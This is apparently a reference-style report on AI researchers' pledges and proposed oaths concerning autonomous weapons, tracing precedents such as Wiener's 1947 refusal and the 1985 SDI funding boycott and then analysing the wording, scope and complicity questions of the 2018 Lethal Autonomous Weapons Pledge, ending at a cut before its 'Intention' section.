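# Pledges and Proposed Oaths by AI Researchers on Weapons and Safety

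## Kinds of promise and how to read them

Pledges and oaths by artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are public promises about how they will use their skills and what they will refuse to build. Most date from after 2015 and concern either weapons or the safety of AI itself. They belong to a wider group of signed texts that includes open letters asking governments for a ban, staff letters asking an employer to drop a military contract, lists of ethical principles, and proposals that AI practitioners swear an oath as doctors do. The best-known promise about weapons is the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge ("the 2018 pledge"), which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, organised in 2018. In 2026, companies that employ signers of that pledge or are led by them took on military AI work, and the exact wording of what people had signed became much more important.

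People use the names of these texts loosely, so an invented case may help to clarify what they mean. An engineer works for a firm that makes image-recognition software, and an army wants to buy the software for drones that choose their own targets.

- The engineer publishes the sentence "I will not work on drones that choose their own targets." This is a pledge, a public promise about the signer's own conduct.
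- She signs a text that reads "Governments should ban such drones." This is an open letter or statement, which gives a view or asks others to act. She could join the drone project the next morning and break no promise, though her friends might think less of her.
- She and her firm both put their names to a list of principles, one of which is "AI should respect human dignity." This is a charter, and a signature shows endorsement. The firm may go on to argue that its drones comply.
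- With two hundred colleagues she writes to the management: "Turn down the army's order." This is an employee petition.
- Years earlier, at her graduation, she stood up with her class and swore to use her knowledge to harm no one. This is an oath, a promise sworn on entering a profession, usually in a ceremony. The model is the doctors' Hippocratic oath, and scientists have copied it: Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, traces the origin of one that the University of Buenos Aires had used at science graduations for more than two decades.

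A text's title is a poor guide to what kind of text it is. In the 1980s, American physicists promised in writing to take no money for missile defence, but the document was known as a petition. Some texts make a request of governments in one paragraph and a promise in the next. The grammar usually shows which is which, since "we will not" is a promise and "governments should" is a request.

### Four questions

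Even among pledges, the commitments vary a great deal. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. Whom does the promise bind? When a chief executive signs as a private person, the company has promised nothing. When the company signs, its engineers have made no personal promise that they would carry with them to the next job.
2. Which acts does it rule out or require? "I will not build" is narrower than "I will not support", which might cover selling an ordinary tool to a weapons maker, or investing in one.
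3. How long does it last, and how does a signer leave it? If a text has no end date and no procedure for withdrawing, a signer who has changed her mind can say so in public or can let the matter drop, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the second course from a breach.
4. Who judges a breach, and what follows? A medical board can take away a doctor's licence. The keeper of a list of signatures can strike off a name.

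### Weapons, models and contracts

In this report, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites slightly broader United Nations guidance, which covers systems that identify, select and engage targets of any kind without human intervention.

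Human control over weapons comes in degrees. A person may approve every strike, which is called having a human "in the loop". A weapon may instead pick and attack targets by itself while a supervisor, who is "on the loop", watches and can call it off. In the most autonomous case, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. Only the first arrangement clearly falls outside the definition above, and even there the person can have little real control. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each name on a software-generated list does, in a sense, decide on each attack. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross uses in its call for binding rules, is meant to exclude such cursory approval, but how much time, information and freedom to refuse an operator needs is disputed. A promise about autonomous weapons may therefore leave out much of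 the AI work that helps people choose targets faster.

On 21 November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to one. The conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and postponed deciding whether that text will be binding.

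Much of the difficulty in reading AI pledges comes from work done before there is an identifiable weapon. Dual-use research serves both civilian and military ends. For example, a better method for recognising objects in photographs can help a farmer count sheep and help a missile find a truck. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, make the problem harder because they can be put to many uses their developers did not choose. The same model can draft a school timetable, write software and summarise intelligence reports, and a customer can make it part of a weapon even if its developers never wrote code for one.

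The contract of sale often sets the permitted uses of such a model. A company can write in red lines, which are uses it rules out in advance. A government may prefer an "any lawful use" term (some contracts and reports say "all lawful uses"), which lets it use the model for anything the law permits. No treaty specifically prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so this term keeps a model out of them only where the general laws of war or the buyer's own national rules forbid that use. An engineer who has pledged never to help build such weapons may therefore find that whether her work is used in them depends on a clause she did not negotiate and perhaps has not seen.

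### Wiener's refusal, 1947

Scientists met most of these problems long before AI. Lemarchand recounts that the British government consulted the physicist Michael Faraday during the Crimean War about attacking the enemy with poison gas. Faraday answered that it was possible but inhumane, and refused to take part. The closest case to computing is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener worked on automatic anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Afterwards an engineer, from Boeing according to Triclot, wrote to ask him for a copy of a wartime paper for a guided missile project.

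Wiener refused to send the engineer the paper, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that anyone who did not want to take part in that had to take responsibility for what he shared and with whom. He admitted that his refusal would achieve little, because the paper belonged to the government and the engineer could request it there. Wiener could therefore "only protest pro forma".

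Wiener's statement about the future is weaker than its reputation. Triclot says Wiener swore not to publish work that militarists could misuse, but Wiener wrote that he did "not expect to publish" any such work, which is closer to a forecast than a vow. It applied only to him, stated no period, and left him to judge which results were dangerous. He still seems to have meant it. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) describes how he turned down all research grants from the US Department of Defense and suffered for it. American cybernetics became centered in two laboratories with military funding, and MIT chose Jerome Wiesner rather than Wiener to head its new cybernetics unit.

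The sharpest criticism of the refusal came within months, in *Pure Science*, an article by James Fenwick (1947) for the socialist paper *Labor Action*. Fenwick called the refusal honourable but asked where it would stop. Nobody can tell in advance which findings will have a military use, so a scientist who withholds the dangerous ones seems to have grounds for withholding everything. This is the dual-use problem, and Wiener does not answer it in his letter. Fenwick also doubted that one person's refusal could matter much once research had become collective work that only big business or the state could pay for. That objection still applies to AI, where training a leading model takes a large company's resources.

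### The pledge against missile defence money, 1985 to 1986

Four decades later, physicists and engineers found a partial way round Fenwick's question. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, a large research programme that soon began inviting universities to apply for funds. At Cornell University, a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, started a campaign against taking the money. In June 1985 they began circulating a text that presented refusal as "one step towards halting this dangerous program", and Physics Today printed it the next month. John Kogut and Michael Weissman began a similar drive at the University of Illinois, and the two campaigns later merged.

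The wording that the American Physical Society reproduces gives the reasons before the promise. The signers thought SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", and feared that any researcher who took part would lend a university's good name to the programme while it was seeking support in Congress. They wrote, "we pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and encouraged others to join them. Computer scientists wrote their own versions. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985) committed its eight signers, including Richard Karp, not to "apply for or accept support from" the SDI office.

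The Berkeley text is very well drafted. A signer could tell whether her laser research was covered by reading the sponsor's name on the grant, and so could anyone else. She did not have to guess what the research might lead to in twenty years. But she could do the same research with money from another part of the Pentagon without breaking her promise. The text also has no end date, no way to withdraw and nobody to judge a breach.

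The pledge gained signatures quickly. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, Physics Today reported. By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physicists at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* put the share at Princeton at 75 per cent in physics and 60 per cent in mathematics. The fullest count, in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (June 1986), was 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students by 13 May, with majorities in 59 physics departments. In October 1986 the organisers claimed nearly 7,000 names, including almost 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against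 Reagan's 'star wars'* reported. The later totals are the organisers' own, and there seems to be no count of how many signers kept the promise.

Most of the signers were also free to sign, at least in the sense that they chose their own grants. Staff at government and industrial laboratories usually had little say over where their money came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. So they wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) instead. Its sponsors included the physicist Philip Anderson and the computer scientists John Backus and Kenneth Thompson. The letter expressed "serious concerns" about SDI and asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, but it did not commit its signers to refuse any work. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists and engineers had signed by October. AI researchers employed by companies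 today are mostly in the same position as the laboratory staff, so for some of them a pledge like the professors' could also amount to a promise to resign.

The officials in charge of SDI said the pledge did not make it harder to find researchers. In August 1985 their office already had close to 2,000 applications from academic scientists, and Dwight Duston, who worked in the branch that paid for university research, dismissed the opposition as "two or three universities that don't like what we're doing", in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. That figure is too early to settle the question, since petitions had then reached only about a dozen campuses, but there are other signs that the supply of researchers held up. At Cornell, where the campaign began, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members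 had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said in 1986 that only a small percentage of the country's technical and engineering people had signed and that very little SDI work was basic research anyway. Worden had an obvious interest in saying so, but a boycott strongest in university physics departments would have kept away the researchers the programme needed least.

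Many physicists who disliked SDI did not share the pledge's reasoning either. A polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society for the Union of Concerned Scientists, itself a critic of the programme. Respondents opposed deployment by 62 to 23 per cent but favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21. Others objected to the pressure on colleagues. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the worry about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research. Some of the Cornell campaigners at first wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but gave up the idea. The university instead required applicants to state that Cornell allowed no classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

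A threat of consequences came instead from the Defense Department. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in seeing the department's money go, even for basic research, to places where someone was outspoken in rejecting its aims.

The organisers had some apparent success on funding. Kogut had said that the aim was to slow SDI's growth and so give Congress time to think again. Congress then cut the request for fiscal year 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, expected it to cut the next one from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less. Scribner attributes the cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger in Congress over the administration's new reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thousands of physicists saying in public that the shield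 would not work may well have added to the technical doubts, but the same physicists were also writing reports and answering polls, so nobody can separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the argument. Physics as a whole did not move away from military money while the signatures were coming in. Physics Today noted in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of the field's research.

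## The pledge against autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2018

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, to support a new campaign to ban "killer robots". Russell (2022) recalls answering that computer scientists could perhaps start with a code of conduct, along the lines of "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". The campaign, however, wanted a treaty. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed a text that asked governments to act but included no promises by the researchers themselves. They made their own promise three years later, in the 2018 pledge.

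Clearpath Robotics, a 56-employee Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, had already pledged in August 2014 not to manufacture "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), believed that no company had done this before. Clearpath's clients included the Canadian and US defence departments, and it meant to keep them, so the promise could have cost it sales. It defined a killer robot narrowly, as a system in which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action, and continued to sell other military robots, for instance for logistics or reconnaissance.

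### Two letters to governments

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, announced the first letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the letter.

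The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned mainly of an arms race. The signers predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, the others would almost inevitably follow. Because such weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, the signers expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and sure to reach the black market. The signers acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but worried that it would also lower the threshold for going to war. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

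The letter does not commit signers to refuse any work. The nearest passage only describes most AI researchers as having "no interest in building AI weapons", just as most chemists have none in building chemical ones. The organisers relied on this lack of a commitment when they answered a critic, Sam Wallace, who had called their ban as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons at the height of the cold war. In *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied that they were proposing an arms control treaty and had never asked for "unilateral relinquishment".

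The second letter came from company founders, in August 2017. A group of government experts had been due to hold its first meeting on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions to the United Nations. The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wrote that they felt "especially responsible in raising this alarm" because others might turn their companies' technology into weapons. They offered the diplomats technical advice and implored states "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but made no commitment about their own products.

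The founders' letter did not use the word "ban" either. The word comes from the press release, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), which put the number of companies at nearly 100, from 26 countries. Fortune (2017), which counted 116 signers, noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release. A year later, the Future of Life Institute said the founders, by then 137 of them, had asked the United Nations to ban the weapons.

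### The 2018 text, clause by clause

By then the convention's consensus rule had become an obstacle to the requests. At a meeting in early 2018, the vast majority of the 82 countries present wanted to begin work on a binding instrument, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, but France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm. He said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action", in the press release by Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. The Verge, in a report reproduced by MacSurfer (2018), noted that some signatories had also signed the earlier letters but had never before promised individually not to develop such weapons.

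The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) opens by stating that AI "is poised to play an increasing role in military systems" and calling for a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses. The signers therefore accepted some military uses. CNNMoney (2018) wrongly reported that the letter called military use "patently unacceptable". A signer could help an army with translation or supply without breaking the pledge. Russell, who signed, thinks that better detection of surprise attacks could do good, and that scientists have some obligation to help people who are willing to die to protect them.

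The pledge then states its moral premise, that the decision to kill someone "should never be delegated to a machine". The signers argue that machines would otherwise make decisions for which "others – or nobody – will be culpable". Russell reports that defenders of the weapons dispute this, because anyone who launches an attack with criminal intent or criminal negligence can still be charged. But the word "never" makes the premise stronger than the reason given for it. A signer who takes the word literally would object even to a machine that made no mistakes and whose commander was held responsible for every shot.

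The pragmatic argument does depend on consequences. The signers wrote that autonomous weapons would destabilise every country by "removing the risk, attributability, and difficulty of taking human lives". An attacker would risk no soldiers, could hide its identity and would need few people. Russell illustrates the fear with a scenario he calls speculative, in which a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and a small group could launch them all at once because no one has to steer them. The signers added that one group acting alone could start an arms race the world has no means to manage, and that "stigmatizing and preventing" such a race should be a high priority.

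The signers then call on governments, as a traditional open letter would, to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. In the same paragraph, they say that because such laws are currently absent, they choose to hold themselves "to a high standard". They promise that, where lethal autonomous weapons are concerned, they "will neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. They end by asking companies, leaders and other individuals to join them.

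### Whom it binds and what it forbids

The Future of Life Institute (2018) invited people to sign "either as an individual or on behalf of your organization". DeepMind signed as a company, and its three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, signed as individuals. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at DeepMind's owner, Google, also signed as an individual. CNNMoney reported that Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had signed, hoped that major companies would join or at least "follow Google's lead" in setting rules for their own technology, which suggests that Google had not signed. A month before the pledge, Google had issued principles under which it would not develop weapons designed primarily to inflict harm.

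The pledge does not mention parent companies, subsidiaries or staff. A subsidiary cannot normally commit its owner, so DeepMind's signature is most naturally read as covering only DeepMind. An owner can still sell a subsidiary's technology to an army, and the subsidiary may have no say. An engineer who joined DeepMind in 2019 made no promise by accepting the job. The company's signature might have limited the projects it gave her, but it would not have bound her after she left. Dean's signature did not bind the researchers under him, although he might have had to consider whether approving their work counted as taking part in it.

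As for the acts, "participate in" and "support" each apply to development, manufacture, trade and use. Participation is fairly easy to recognise. "Support" is much harder, as the image-recognition engineer from the previous section would soon find out:

- She writes the software with which a drone chooses people to attack. This is participation.
- Her firm sells a general recognition tool to the drone's maker, and she adapts it knowing what it is for. Most people would call this support, if not participation.
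- The firm sells the same tool to a thousand customers, and one of them builds it into a drone without telling anyone. The pledge has no word such as "knowingly", so a strict reader could object even here, but hardly anyone who publishes or sells software could keep a promise that strict.
- She buys shares in the drone's maker, or writes an article defending its product. In ordinary English both are support. It is doubtful that many signers had them in mind.

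In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including Clearpath, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them. They also asked the rest of the field not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons (Fortune, 2022). This wording is tighter than that of the 2018 pledge, because "authorize" and "enable" plainly cover licensing and sales, which the 2018 text leaves readers to infer. Lucid, a company that signed the 2018 pledge, made a broader commitment of its own. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), which collects reasons for signing, includes Lucid's statement that it would not allow anyone to use its AI technology for weaponry. That covers all weapons, autonomous or not, so Lucid does not have to decide which ones count.

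### Which weapons count

The pledge describes autonomous weapons only in passing, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Armies have owned machines that fit this description for decades, and if the pledge covers them, its signers have renounced ordinary air defence. Quillette (2018) pointed out a month after the launch that Aegis and Patriot, two American air and missile defence systems, meet a very similar Pentagon definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Verge that at least 30 nations had supervised autonomous weapons for defence against rockets and missiles.

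The organisers answered this in the press release but not in the pledge. In the release, Conn defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition excludes systems that only defend against other weapons, "since 'lethal' implies killing a human". Russell likewise calls missile defences autonomous but not lethal.

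In 2015 Walsh had drawn a different distinction, between offensive and defensive weapons. The philosopher Jai Galliott had cited the Phalanx, a gun system that the Australian navy uses for close defence, as proof that autonomous weapons already existed. Walsh replied in The Conversation that the letter sought to ban only offensive weapons and that its signers had "nothing against defensive weapons".

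The two tests give different results for a sentry gun. In the same article, Walsh described the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He wrote that in automatic mode it will kill an intruder up to four kilometres away who does not unambiguously surrender. Because it guards a border, an engineer could call it defensive and sign the 2015 letter in good conscience. But the 2018 press release covers it, because it kills people without anyone deciding to. Patriot and Aegis are also hard to classify under the 2018 test, because both can fire at aircraft with people on board. So are the Israeli drones that CNNMoney mentioned, which attack radar installations on their own, because somebody may be operating the radar.

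Scharre thought the real debate lay in "the middle space", on which he found the press release somewhat ambiguous. For example, a gun turret might pick out people and fire on them while a supervisor watches and can stop it. The press release seems to cover this turret because no person makes the final decision to fire, but a signer relying on the pledge's own wording could say that a human was able to intervene. The Verge imagined the reverse, a turret that waits for a person who rubber-stamps each shot. That turret would conflict with the pledge's moral premise, but the promise probably does not cover it.

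In a later position paper, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge, treated systems with a human in the loop as exempt. To its knowledge, these included every system then used in drone warfare. Under the Institute's reading, a signer may write software that finds targets for drones, as long as a person approves each strike.

### How long it lasts and who judges

The phrase "These currently being absent" could mean that the promise is a stopgap, which ends once strong international laws exist, or it could only explain why the signers were promising now, in which case the promise has no end. The difference would matter under a partial ban but not a complete one. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered a limited ban on small weapons that target people. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration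 of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell, who was there, writes that such a treaty would stop swarms of small weapons but leave the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. A signer who took the promise for a stopgap might then feel free to work on those larger weapons.

States have so far not agreed on a complete or partial ban, so the promise still applies under either reading.

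The pledge has no procedure for withdrawing. A signer could presumably ask the Institute to take her name off the list, but it is not clear that this would release her from a public promise. The pledge also names no one to judge whether signers have kept it. The signers hold "ourselves" to a standard, so each judges her own conduct, and the Institute has given itself no role beyond keeping the list. The sign-up form invites people to add their names "to express your support", and a note below it refers to "this letter", so some people may have signed to endorse a cause without realizing they were making a promise.

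### Signers and signatures

At the launch, Conn reported that more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed the pledge. Besides DeepMind, the organisations included University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, Clearpath and the European Association for AI. The individuals included Musk, Russell, Bengio, Walsh, the AI researchers Anca Dragan and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the British member of parliament Alex Sobel.

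Sources soon differed on how many organisations had signed. *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, an NPR report on WHYY's site, gave more than 170. By late August, *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), from the US defence information centre DSIAC, put the number at nearly 300, although the Institute's own 2018 tally was 240. In August 2026 the pledge page showed 5,218 signatures.

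The 2015 letter has 34,378 signers, more than six times as many as the pledge. This may be partly because people are more willing to make a request than a promise. But anyone could sign either text, and most signers of the letter were not AI researchers. Russell counts 4,667 researchers among them and nearly 27,000 others. The pledge's total has no such breakdown, so it is unknown how many researchers signed the letter but not the pledge.

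According to the signature page of the 2015 letter, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), every published name goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The label "verified" means that the Institute has also been in direct contact with the person or that the person has announced the signature in public. Pirate Wires reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that when the Institute published a different letter in March 2023, the rapper Ja Rule seemed to appear among the signers, and the Institute stopped displaying new names until its vetting caught up. At best the checks establish that a real person signed, and they do not cover the signer's work at the time or afterward.

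Many signers also gave up little by making the promise. According to the 2015 letter, most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons, and a professor of machine translation lost nothing by promising not to. Clearpath gave up more because it had military clients. Others would have to make a sacrifice only if their employers moved towards weapons work, as some did in 2026.

### Would the weapons spare civilians?

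The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been arguing since at least 2013 that a ban might lead to more innocent deaths. He notes that human soldiers kill civilians out of revenge, fear or frustration, or because their orders are unclear. Even well-meaning people see what they expect to see, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that there might even be a moral imperative to use such machines if they came to obey the laws of war better than people do. The Pentagon's spokesperson similarly told CNNMoney on the day of the launch that AI could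 mean fewer civilian casualties.

Arkin made a cautious proposal in his half of a printed debate, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. He would confine the machines to narrow missions such as countersniper work, in wars between states, alongside soldiers and with a human override. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until they could outperform people, and he was not averse to a ban if that goal proved out of reach. Arkin and the signers of the pledge could thus have agreed in 2018 that nobody should field such a weapon yet. They disagreed about research, which he wanted to continue, and the pledge makes no exception for weapons that prove more humane than soldiers.

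Russell accepts that AI may learn to recognise legitimate targets better than people do, though he doubts that it could in 2015. He objects that the argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons about as often as they use drones now, and against similar targets. If a new weapon halved the civilian deaths per strike but armies struck five times as often, two and a half times as many civilians would die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) gives a reason to expect more strikes: the loss of its own soldiers makes endless war politically impossible for an aggressor, and autonomous weapons would reduce that loss.

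There is little hard evidence on either side. Arkin was predicting how well machines that nobody had built would behave, and Russell is predicting how governments and warlords will behave. An engineer has some influence over the machines but almost none over governments or warlords, which seems a fair reason for her to refuse the work even if she finds Arkin persuasive about the technology.

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons whatever the casualty figures showed. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still considers it wrong for reasons that do not depend on outcomes, which he derives from the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must spare civilians. His position is close to the "never" in the pledge.

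Arkin also told colleagues who thought they could stay out of military work that any research worth doing will end up in a military system somewhere, and that turning down a particular source of funds does not absolve anyone. This is a strong objection to the physicists' 1985 promise, which depended entirely on who was paying. The 2018 pledge depends on what the work produces, so it avoids the objection about funding, but signatories' useful research could still end up in military systems.

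### What if the major powers go ahead?

Scharre doubted that the pledge would change much. He told CNNMoney that it might affect the next United Nations meeting but would not "materially change" how the United States, China and Russia approach AI. He told The Verge that most governments already agreed with its main promise, and that AI researchers had not engaged with policymakers long enough to explain their worries. Aguirre spoke in 2018 of a "limited window" before countries deployed the weapons widely. Only two years later, according to a United Nations report that Russell cites, Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya.

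In 2015 the organisers replied to Wallace that they wanted a treaty, not unilateral sacrifice. That reply works less well for the pledge, because its signers did give something up unilaterally, though they did so as individuals and companies, and no state disarmed. The Future of Life Institute (2020) has also denied that a country without such weapons would be defenceless, arguing that the best defence against drones is not more drones and that systems aimed at other weapons need no human control. This answers the worry about defence but does little to address deterrence, or a general's wish to match an enemy's speed in attack.

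Bengio argued for acting first on different grounds, telling The Guardian at the launch that shaming the companies and armed forces that build autonomous weapons could turn public opinion against them. He said American companies had stopped making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty that bans them. Walsh had argued in 2015 that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions even where states had broken or not ratified the bans. The Verge pointed to results in AI research itself, such as the promise that the South Korean university KAIST made under threat of a boycott earlier in 2018.

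The landmine example supports only part of Bengio's argument. Stigma affected companies in a country outside the landmine treaty, but most countries had already signed it, and the treaty probably created much of the stigma. Russell also links stigma to treaties. He thinks a ban on small weapons alone would be better than nothing, but worries that it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and so remove the stigma.

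Biological weapons are a better precedent for stigma that comes before law. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, renounced them unilaterally in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed. But according to Russell, Nixon acted because he had become convinced that the weapons would make the United States less secure. Russell made the same argument about autonomous weapons to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, which made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British.

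## When general AI research counts as work on weapons

Signers of the 2018 pledge promised not to "support" lethal autonomous weapons, but the text does not define how direct a contribution must be to count as support. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that many AI-powered weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research, and that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may affect combat.

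Suppose that an army fields a drone that finds and attacks people without anyone approving each strike. Four people's work has gone into it:

- An academic published an object detector, a program that draws a box around each thing it recognises in an image and labels it. She put the code online for anyone to use.
- An engineer helped to train a general-purpose model at a large AI company. The company sold the model to the army, which uses it to plan the drone's missions.
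- A contractor at an arms firm took the academic's detector and retrained it to recognise enemy soldiers in the drone's video.
- A safety researcher at the engineer's company taught the model to follow instructions reliably and to refuse dangerous requests.

If all four had signed the pledge, the contractor would have broken it, because he took part in developing the weapon. It is harder to say whether the other three would have broken it.

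### Degrees of complicity

Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Their definition excludes people who commit a wrong together, because each bears full responsibility for it. It also excludes people whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong that is wholly in the past.

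In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Reagle applies these categories to facial recognition. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full participants in the harm. A researcher who develops a better recognition algorithm contributes to the harm without participating in it, and may not deserve any blame. The contractor in the drone case resembles the consultants, and the academic resembles the researcher.

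Lepora and Goodin express the degree of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential her part was, how close it came to the harm and whether it was reversible. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, because he did not act voluntarily. His responsibility is therefore zero, and both terms are multiplied by it. Someone who shares none of the robbers' purpose can still be to blame through the first term, which combines responsibility, badness and contribution.

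Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, and *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, calls the framework "a bit clunky". But it helps separate facts that remove blame from facts that only reduce it.

The threshold for complicity on this account is low because, according to the review, Lepora and Goodin want people to recognise early that they have "a case to answer". Some will have a good answer. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. All four people in the drone case have a case to answer on this account. Stricter accounts, designed for criminal liability, require that the harm would have been much less likely without the person's act and that she knew she risked contributing to it. The academic would probably not be complicit on those accounts.

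All of this assumes that the drone is wrong. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who defended remotely piloted drones in just wars because they spare soldiers unnecessary risk. If the same reasoning justifies autonomous weapons, then in a just war the four have not contributed to a wrong. A signer who came to accept this view would still have to consider her promise, which was not to support any such weapons, including justified ones. Complicity and promise-breaking are therefore separate questions, though the same tests help answer both.

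### Intention

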